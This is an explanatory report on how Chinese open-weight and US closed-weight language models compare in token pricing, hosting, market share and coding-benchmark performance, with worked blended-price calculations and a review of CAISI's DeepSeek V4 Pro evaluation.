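# Chinese open-weight and US closed-weight AI models: price, performance and market share

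## What open-weight and closed-weight models are, and who makes them

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Developers of closed-weight models keep the model on computers that they or their partners control and sell access to it. The best-known Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai) publish most of their strong models, while the leading US companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) keep their strongest models closed. Since early 2025, the Chinese open-weight models have come closer to the US closed-weight models in performance, usually at a lower price, and many software developers now build on them. The usual measures of performance, price and use are easy to misread.

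### Weights, tokens and agents

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a program feeds the model a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) compares the weights to dials. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with these files and a standard program for running them has the whole working model and can train it further on their own data.

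Anyone can download an open-weight model, but fewer people can run one. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for running Z.ai's model of that name at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Many large models reduce the computing work with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights to produce each piece of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The active weights determine most of the computing work, but the machine still has to hold all the weights in memory. Meta advertises its smaller Muse Spark Open (816 billion weights, 42 billion active) as able to run on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktops, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

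Open source is a stricter standard than open weights, though headlines use the terms interchangeably. An open-source model should come with enough code and information about its training for outsiders to study how it was made, and published weights alone do not provide that. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This report follows Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026), which counts a model as open-weight if its weights are available on a public platform, whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses.

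Models take in and produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers list prices in dollars per million tokens and charge more for output than for input. Asking a chatbot one question uses few tokens, but an agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools, uses far more. If the task is to fix a bug, for example, the model requests a file, and a surrounding program called the harness fetches it. The model then proposes a change, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and returns the results to the model. The loop continues until the work is done or the budget runs out. At each step the model receives the record of everything so far, so most of the tokens in a long task are input that the seller's computers have already processed. Sellers call this cached input and bill it at a large discount. The same model can do better in one harness than in another because the harness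 controls what the model sees and which tools it has.

### Why many companies can sell the same model

Running a trained model is called inference, and a company that does this on its own computers for paying customers is an inference provider. The developer of a closed-weight model provides it directly and may also let a few large cloud companies do so. Any company with the hardware can provide an open-weight model. Companies other than the developer have not paid for the training, which is often the most expensive part, so they only need to cover the cost of running the model plus some profit. If the developer charges much more than that, they can offer the identical model for less.

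What people may do with an open-weight model depends on its licence, the legal terms that come with the files. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Some other Chinese models have stricter terms. Under K3's licence, Willison reports, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. GLM-5.3 has a milder condition. Only organisations with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars must go through a security review before offering the model as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

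Competition among hosts does not guarantee a price below the developer's. Willison counted seven providers selling K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. AI寒武纪 (2026), in *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4”*, noted in June that Western hosts charged roughly double DeepSeek's price for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Having several hosts does limit the developer's freedom to raise the price, since customers can get the same model elsewhere, and it lets companies that don't want their data on Chinese servers use a Chinese model. AI寒武纪 also warned of uneven quality among the hosts of GLM-5.2, and found that providers differed in how much of the maximum text length they supported for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model.

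Developers of open-weight models have reasons to let rivals sell access to them. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in an interview with Krywko that publishing the weights lets such a company draw on computing capacity that others have already paid for, while it still sells its own subscriptions and access.

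Routers and download hubs also connect this market, and people cite their statistics as evidence of market share. A router gives software developers one connection to many models and passes each request to a provider. The best known is OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August 2026. Its records show how many tokens each model processed for OpenRouter's customers, but do not cover customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. A download hub stores the files of open-weight models. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn survey. ModelScope is an alternative. Download counts leave out closed-weight models, which have no files on the hubs, and do not show what people did with the files afterwards.

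### Chinese or US, open or closed

Both China and the US produce open-weight and closed-weight models. Much commentary nonetheless treats "Chinese" and "open" as one property and "US" and "closed" as another. The headline of Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* is typical, although the article also describes US companies that publish weights.

| | Open-weight | Closed-weight |
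|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba), MiniMax M3 | Qwen3.6 Plus (Alibaba), MiMo-V2-Pro at its release (Xiaomi) |
| **US** | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia), Inkling (Thinking Machines), Muse Spark Open (Meta), Ergo (Amazon) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Argon (Google), Muse Wonder (Meta) |

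The table classifies developers by the location of their headquarters, as Lambert and Brand do. They call this an imperfect proxy because it doesn't account for the nationality of the people who did the work. It also leaves a few developers out of the table, such as the French company Mistral, whose models were briefly, around the start of 2024, the ones people most often adapted for their own use.

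Several companies make both open-weight and closed-weight models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but sells others only as a service. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss but not those of the GPT-6 series. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Comparing "Chinese models" with "US models" therefore mixes the effects of the developer's nationality with those of publishing the weights. For example, competition among outside hosts cannot explain a low price for a Chinese closed-weight model.

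A model can also switch between closed and open. The evidence that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro did so is thin. The Chinese website 天天值得买 (2026) listed it as closed when describing a March ranking in *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板*, while other MiMo models have been open from the start. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 clearly did switch, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. Mozilla's survey has a separate label, "weights promised, not shipped", for models between the two categories. Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview on those terms in July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Such a model is closed in practice until its weights are released.

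### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta did most to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. Mistral's models briefly overtook it in popularity, but Llama 3, released in April 2024 with a stronger version in July, made Meta the default choice for people building on open models. DeepSeek, a company from Hangzhou, ended that period with two releases. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and R1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, followed in January 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, treats R1 as the signal that Chinese laboratories could approach the frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date, despite US limits on chip exports. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and OpenAI published gpt-oss that August.

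The pace picked up in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and its results near those of the top US closed-weight models unsettled the view, then common among Western analysts, that Chinese models were at least six months behind, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Then came K3 in July, and Thinking Machines, the start-up of the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, entered the open-weight field in the same week with Inkling. For three of the Chinese releases that followed GLM-5.2, the launch and the publication of the weights fell on different days:

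| Model | Launch | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |

Krywko dates the K3 launch to 17 July, but the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives 16 July. The delays of 11, 14 and 12 days had different reasons. Moonshot said in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, that it was still settling technical details with inference partners. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back to strengthen the safeguards because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned. The choice of date changes the estimated time gap between open and closed models by about two weeks.

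*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare open-weight and closed models over time. By early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on that index, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones. The other main Chinese releases were GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 and the Qwen3.8 models. The closed models also included Anthropic's Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4. The US open-weight group had grown quickly. Amazon added Ergo on 1 December and published a comparison with it (Amazon, 2026) that includes Muse Spark Open, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' newer Inkling 2 Small. Raschka ranked Ergo first among the US open-weight models but below K3.1 Pro.

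### What "convergence" could mean

Commentators who say Chinese open-weight and US closed-weight models are converging may mean that the models' prices are becoming equal, that their performance is, or that a dollar now buys the same amount of finished work from either.

Comparisons at equal price usually use list prices, which have moved in both directions. In August DeepSeek raised its output price to several times the old level, the first list-price rise for an open model according to Mozilla. This narrowed the price gap with closed-weight models without making DeepSeek's models any better. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a stronger model than K3, at a third less. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was then the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Opus 5.5. Whether prices had converged by late October therefore depended on which US model was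 used for comparison.

How the models rank depends on the test. In Amazon's comparison, K3.1 Pro beat every closed-weight model on one public coding benchmark. But the current closed-weight models were clearly ahead of all the open ones on Amazon's own held-out coding tasks, which no developer can have trained a model on because they are not public. Amazon sells one of the models in the comparison, so the second result calls for some caution, but Ergo also scored well below the closed models on those tasks.

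Performance per dollar combines price and performance, and it can stay the same while the prices and performance of two models converge. Suppose a closed-weight model solves eight tasks in ten at $2.00 per attempt. Ten attempts cost $20, so each solved task costs $2.50. An open-weight model that solves five in ten at $1.25 per attempt also costs $2.50 per solved task. If the open model improves to eight in ten and its developer raises the price to $2.00, the two models match on price and performance, but a solved task still costs $2.50 with either. If instead the open model stays the same and the closed model's price drops to $1.00 per attempt, the prices are closer than before, but a solved task costs $1.25 with the closed model and $2.50 with the open one.

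The cost of an attempt depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as on its list price. AI寒武纪 complained that GLM-5.2 was cheaper per token than GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus, but reasoned at such length before answering that it was still rather expensive to run.

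## Comparing the price of tokens

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge different rates for input, output and cached input. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $4 per million tokens of input, $20 per million tokens of output and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input. DeepSeek also charges these three rates for V4 Flash, and doubles them during the Chinese working day. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates in September 2026, Opus 5.5 cost 18 times as much as V4 Flash for input, 29 times as much for cached input and 30 times as much for output. A blended price combines the rates into one figure by dividing total spending by total tokens.

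### From list price to blended price

The blended price weights each rate by the share of tokens that falls under it:

blended price = (uncached input share × input price) + (cached input share × cached input price) + (output share × output price)

The shares depend on the work, so they have to come from usage records. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the router between December 2025 and November 2026. OpenRouter sorts its customers' access keys into agentic and human ones by how they behave, for example by how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. In November the agentic keys sent 94 tokens of input for every token of output, and 91% of their input came from a cache, according to Zhang (2026), in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*, an account of the study for the Chinese technology site ifanr. Out of 95 tokens, about 8.5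 are uncached input, 85.5 are cached input and 1 is output. The September rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and those for Opus 5.5 then give:

| | Share of tokens | Opus 5.5 rate | Opus 5.5 cost | V4 Flash rate (off-peak) | V4 Flash cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 8.9% | $4.00 | $0.356 | $0.22 | $0.020 |
| Cached input | 90.0% | $0.20 | $0.180 | $0.007 | $0.006 |
| Output | 1.1% | $20.00 | $0.211 | $0.66 | $0.007 |
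| **Blended, per million tokens** | | | **$0.75** | | **$0.033** |

At peak hours, V4 Flash costs $0.066. DeepSeek counts 35 of the week's 168 hours as peak, so the average cost for an agent that runs around the clock is about $0.04, roughly one-nineteenth of the Opus price.

Uncached input makes up less than a tenth of the tokens but almost half of the Opus bill, so confusing shares of tokens with shares of spending leads to mistakes. When Anthropic cut the cached rate of its larger Fable model from $1 to $0.25 and left the other rates unchanged, Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimated the saving at 70 to 75%, reasoning that cached input accounts for 96 to 99% of coding agents' spending. On OpenRouter's mix, cached input is 90% of the tokens but only 39% of the spending on the older Fable 5, so the cut lowers the blended price from $2.32 to $1.64,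 or 29%.

The assumed mix of tokens can also change which model is cheaper. Price trackers commonly assume three input tokens for every output token and no caching, which suits short questions to a chatbot. On that assumption, Opus 5.5 costs $8.00 per million tokens, more than ten times its price for an agent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 costs $2.15, about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $4.00. For an agent, GLM-5.3 costs more than GPT-6.1 Sol, at $0.41 against $0.37, because Z.ai charges $0.26 for cached input and OpenAI charges $0.10.

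The formula comes close to what customers paid. Using list prices and the agent mix, it predicts blended prices of $0.75 for Opus 5.5 and $0.022 for a version of V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4 Flash. Zhang gives the actual prices on OpenRouter as $0.59 and about $0.02. The formula would match the actual Opus price if Opus users drew about 95% of their input from the cache.

Some projects pay even less per token. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, studied one developer at the electronics manufacturer Pegatron who used Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, which cut the price by 88.6% to $0.57 per million tokens. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) puts the list price of 75.1 billion DeepSeek tokens at about $3,340, or 4.4 cents per million. Most of that was for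 V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, which would cost 10 cents per million off-peak on OpenRouter's mix. The project paid less because 98% of its tokens were cached.

The same project also used 7.2 billion tokens of Claude Opus 5 on a $200 monthly subscription. At list price, the tokens would have cost more than $7,000. Blended prices apply to customers who pay by the token, and subscribers can pay far less.

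### What cache writing adds

The formula leaves out the charge that some sellers make for storing text in the cache. According to Anthropic's 2025 price documentation, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input rate, and storing it for an hour costs twice the input rate. For Opus 5.5, that means $5 or $8 per million tokens instead of $4. Each reread saves $3.80, so one reread recovers the $1 surcharge for five minutes, and two recover the $4 surcharge for an hour.

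Coding agents cache nearly all the input they send. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a mathematics paper that a Claude agent helped to draft and correct, reports that the agent sent 282 tokens of ordinary input, wrote 553,711 to the cache and read 44.4 million back. At the rates given in the paper, cache reads cost $8.88 of the $15.92 total, cache writes $4.43 and output $2.60. Cache writes would have cost half as much without the surcharge.

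If an agent on OpenRouter's mix caches all its uncached input, the blended price of Opus 5.5 rises from $0.75 to $0.84 with five-minute storage and to $1.10 with one-hour storage. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't charge separately for cache writes, so leaving out this charge makes the US models look cheaper in this comparison than they are. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) also lists a cache-write charge for a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

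### Have list prices converged?

US prices fell in steps. Anthropic's Opus models cost $15 for input and $75 for output until late 2025, when Opus 4.5 arrived at $5 and $25, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July kept that price. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic then priced Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 and cut cached input from $0.50 to $0.20. On the agent mix, the new rates are 36% lower than those of Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a 40% reduction for typical workloads, which, according to Franzen, also reflects the smaller number of tokens the model needs.

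OpenAI cut its prices further and faster. Woolf's timeline starts in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input, $30 for output and $0.50 for cached input. By the end of September its replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $2, $10 and $0.10, which is 69% less on the agent mix. Over the same months, the price of the small Luna model fell from $1 for input and $6 for output to $0.10 and $0.50. Google instead scheduled a price rise for Gemini 4 Argon, from an introductory price to $4 for input and $20 for output on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

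DeepSeek cut its prices deeply and then raised them. The last column applies the agent mix throughout, so that only the rates change:

| DeepSeek model and date | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat, early 2025 | $0.27 | $0.07 | $1.10 | $0.099 |
| V4 Flash, April 2026 | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.018 |
| V4 Flash, September 2026, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | $0.033 |
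| V4 Flash, September 2026, peak | $0.44 | $0.014 | $1.32 | $0.066 |
| V4.1 Flash, October 2026, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.022 |

The August rise doubled the off-peak price of V4 Pro on this mix, from 5 to 10 cents, but much of that increase was the end of a 75% launch discount. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, gives V4 Pro's standard rates before the rise, without the discount, as $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, against $1.32 and $3.96 at peak hours after the rise.

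Other Chinese companies came close to DeepSeek's prices with their small models. At the September rates in *Agent in a Bottle*, the agent mix cost $0.033 on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash, the same as on V4 Flash off-peak, and $0.046 on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. The flagships of Z.ai and Moonshot cost far more. Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.1 in April and the same for GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July at $3 and $15, and *GameLogicBench* (2026) reports the same rates in mid-August. K3 cost $0.70 on the agent mix, 40% less than Opus 5. Two months later, Opus 5.5 almost closed the gap by launching at $0.75, but Moonshot reopened it with K3.1 Pro, which cost a third less than K3.

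By October the prices of the two groups overlapped. Most of the rates below come from the October price list in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which gives each rate separately. The Luna rates come from *TSFLab* (2026), the GLM rates from *Agent in a Bottle*, and the V4 Pro rates from DeepSeek's own September prices.

| Model | Weights | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended, agent mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
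| GPT-6 Astra | closed, US | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $2.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed, US | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | $1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed, US | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.75 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open, Chinese | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.46 |
| GLM-5.3 | open, Chinese | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed, US | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | open, Chinese | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $0.10 |
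| GPT-6 Luna | closed, US | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | open, Chinese | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.022 |

K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model, has the same headline price as GPT-6.1 Sol, but running an agent on it costs about 25% more because its cached input is twice as expensive. The difference falls to about 10% once charges for writing to the cache are included. Among small models, GPT-6 Luna and V4.1 Flash cost almost the same.

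How the price gap has changed over time depends on which models are compared. Early in 2025, Anthropic's Opus cost about 18 times as much as DeepSeek's reasoning model on the agent mix. Opus 5.5 now costs about six times as much as V4 Pro, averaged over the week. But Anthropic has since added the more expensive Fable line, and Fable 5.1 costs about 14 times as much as V4 Pro.

Comparing many models at once avoids relying on hand-picked pairs. The Stochastic Parrot, a site that runs automated statistical analyses, compared 358 models from OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 November 2026 in *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026). The median closed-weight model cost $1.98 per million tokens and the median open-weight model $0.35, a ratio of 5.6. The site detected no difference in this ratio between older and newer models. Its headline claim that the gap has not moved in three and a half years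 goes beyond that result, because the margin of error allows for the ratio shrinking by almost half each year or growing by 29%. The catalogue also lists current prices for old models, so the test misses price cuts that companies made after launch. The test weights all models equally regardless of how much they are used, assumes the chatbot mix of three to one, and does not separate Chinese from US developers.

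Competition and lower running costs could both explain the US companies' price cuts. Woolf thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to each other's announcements, and that pressure from cheap substitutes such as DeepSeek explains the size of the Luna cut. OpenAI's own chart partly supports this, because at its old price Luna would have offered worse quality for its cost per task than V4 Pro. Anthropic has said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to run than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. Lower running costs would allow a price cut but not force one, and both companies announced new prices on 22 September, which suggests that rivalry also played a part.

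### Why the average price fell by 84%

The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84%, from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. Customers changed what they bought and how they used it over that period, so the drop does not mean that every model's list price fell by 84% (凤凰网, *OpenRouter年度报告*, 2026).

OpenRouter used Shapley decomposition to divide the fall among several causes. The causes interact, so the saving from each depends on the order in which they happen. Suppose that customers move from Opus 5.5 to V4 Flash while the cached share of their input rises from 55% to 91%, as it did for agents on OpenRouter over the year. With 94 input tokens for each output token, the price falls from $2.10 to $0.03. If caching improves first, it saves $1.35 and the switch saves another $0.71. If customers switch first, the switch saves $1.99 and better caching saves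 only $0.08, because V4 Flash is already cheap. Neither order is the right one, so the Shapley method averages each cause's saving over every possible order. Here that gives $0.71 for caching and $1.35 for the switch. These averages always add up to the total fall.

For the real data, the results were:

- greater use of cached input: 33 percentage points
- the move to open-weight models: 28 points
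- a larger share of input in the mix: 16 points
- new models with lower launch prices: 3 points

These make up 80 of the 84 points. A higher ratio of input to output lowers the average price because output is the most expensive kind of token, at about 28 times the price of cached input on OpenRouter. Agents used 61 tokens of input per token of output at the start of the year and 94 in November. In early January, the average price per million tokens was $1.00 for agentic keys and $0.82 for human keys. By the week of 9 November, it had fallen to $0.12 for agentic keys and $0.41 for human keys.

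The decomposition divides up a total but does not show what would have happened without one of the causes. Caching saves money only because sellers discount cached input heavily, so some of the 33 points depend on pricing decisions too. The small figure for new models also leaves out some of the effect of developers' prices, since a customer who leaves Opus for DeepSeek for its lower price counts towards the 28 points.

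Most of the fall came late in the year. YipitData, a market-data company, found that the blended price on OpenRouter had dropped only about 15% by the end of March, before DeepSeek released V4 Flash. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. Prices also fell on a platform run by the web company Vercel, though by less and over a shorter period. Woolf cites Vercel data showing that the cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level by October.

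### One model, fifty hosts

Fifty inference providers sell the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter. According to Zhang, their prices range from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, a 17-fold spread for the same weights.

Caching can produce a spread of about that size even when list prices are the same. At DeepSeek's own off-peak rates, an agent that draws 99% of its input from the cache pays about $0.011 per million tokens, while an agent whose host never caches pays about $0.155. Hosts also differ in how soon they start answering, how fast they generate the answer, how reliably tool calls work and how many requests they can take at once, and customers will pay for these differences. Some customers insist on a host that keeps no copy of their data. Accounts set to require this contributed 22% of OpenRouter's revenue from users this year, up from 9% the year before.

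Prices for open-weight models also change often. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the input and output prices of 421 paid models every day from 22 August to 19 November and counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Nearly half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. Four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price, so prices did not fall steadily. A price comparison for an open-weight model therefore needs to state the date and the host.

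### Why Chinese open-weight models are cheap

Competition between hosts is the explanation most specific to open-weight models. It is consistent with the constant repricing and with the growth in inference providers on OpenRouter from 78 to 131 in a year. However, it explains price changes better than price levels. DeepSeek set its own low prices, and outside hosts of V4 Flash and Kimi K3 mostly charged at least as much as the developers. GLM-5.3 is also open-weight, but using it for an agent costs slightly more than using GPT-6.1 Sol, before cache-writing charges.

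There is better evidence for efficient designs. Among five Chinese mixture-of-experts models, the launch price rises with the number of active weights:

| Model | Active weights | Input price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | $0.14 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23 billion | $0.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | $1.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (standard rate) | 49 billion | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | $2.00 |

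Price is only loosely related to the number of active weights. GLM-5.2 has less than twice the active weights of MiniMax M3 but costs almost five times as much. US companies do not publish the number of active weights in their closed models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese models are more efficiently designed or just smaller.

Efficiency also depends on keeping the hardware busy. Peng and colleagues ran quantized GLM models, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, on Pegatron's own machines. The models' share of the hardware cost was $2.83 per million tokens, about five times what the developer had paid for cached Opus. Large hosts can spread the same costs over many more customers.

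It is plausible that Chinese companies sell tokens at thin margins, but this is hard to prove. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) claims that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of running the models, with private lenders covering the difference. That is an investment analyst's judgement about the whole price war, so it is weak evidence about Chinese companies in particular. DeepSeek may have raised its prices in August because it had been selling too cheaply, or because it was short of computing capacity. The second explanation fits its practice of charging double from 9 to 12 in the morning and from 2 to 6 in the afternoon, Beijing time, when its home customers are at work. Prices from independent hosts suggest that DeepSeek isn't selling at a loss, because some of them sell V4.1 Flash for less than DeepSeek does and they have no obvious reason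 to lose money on somebody else's model.

Some quoted prices reflect temporary discounts. Besides its launch offer on V4 Pro, DeepSeek took 50% off its chat model and 75% off its reasoning model for eight hours a day in early 2025, according to an old version of its price page. OpenRouter also lists free versions of some models, though free periods are harder to document than discounts. US companies offer temporary prices too. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 in June at a temporary $2 and $10, and made the price permanent in August.

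## Testing functional accuracy on realistic coding tasks

Cheap tokens save money only if the code they produce works. Testers measure how often it does by giving models programming tasks and running automatic tests on the results. The best Chinese open-weight models now match the US closed-weight models on some of these benchmarks but are far behind on others.

### From repository to score

SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that OpenAI developed, works much like other coding benchmarks. Each task starts from an issue, a real bug report or change request, in one of 12 popular open-source projects, such as the web framework Django. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before its developers dealt with the issue. When the agent finishes or uses up its budget, the tester runs tests that the agent has not seen, which check that the issue is resolved and that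 nothing else has broken. A task normally counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

The agent can't see these tests while it works, but the tests and the developers' solutions are public online. If a model's training data included them, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

PortBench avoids this problem. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, built it and keeps its tasks private. The agent has to rewrite a command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) in another programming language. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten tool passes, so partial success counts. Suppose an agent rewrites two tools with 100 tests each, and the first passes all of them while the second passes 60. The PortBench score would be 80%, while all-or-nothing scoring would give 50%. A PortBench score of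 44% therefore doesn't mean that a model rewrote 44% of the tools correctly.

Scores depend heavily on how difficult the tasks are. In July, *LLM Benchmark* (2026), a ranking by the developer AkitaOnRails, gave Claude Fable 5 93 points, Kimi K3 89, GLM-5.2 87 and GPT-5.5 85, which are too close to show much about which model is better. Benchmark makers respond to crowding at the top by publishing harder versions. Moonshot reported that K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has agents work in a command-line terminal, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. K3 scored only 13% on version 4.0, according to 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*, so a Terminal-Bench score needs its version number to be meaningful.

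Testers also have to choose a harness and a limit on how much work the agent may do. They can run every model in the same simple harness or run each in its developer's own harness. The second option usually gives higher scores. CAISI stops an agent after 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and after a million on PortBench. Z.ai set no time limit when it ran GLM-5.3 on the security benchmark CyberGym, according to the model card that Cornelißen reproduces. A tight token limit puts models that reason at length at a disadvantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million output tokens on the test suite in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models.

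For an open-weight model, the tester must also pick an inference provider or run the model on its own machines.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, two of them for software. It ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning. To check this set-up, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It ran all the models in the same basic harness with the same token limits.

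| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is held out. Based on standard errors that CAISI published later, the SWE-bench gap is about twice its standard error and the PortBench gap almost six times, so chance could explain much of the first gap but not the second.

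The table gives only weak evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on SWE-bench tasks. V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, but the gap for GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, was 32 points. PortBench may simply be harder than SWE-bench Verified and better at separating strong models from weaker ones. All four models score between 73% and 81% on SWE-bench Verified.

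DeepSeek's technical report presents V4 Pro as about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, an older model. V4 Pro did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek left out of its report, including PortBench.

CAISI also chose its own benchmarks, and it is part of the US Department of Commerce, which is hardly neutral about US and Chinese companies. CAISI says it fixed the list before it had any results. That rules out dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, but it doesn't make the list representative of programming work. CAISI also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks it compared.

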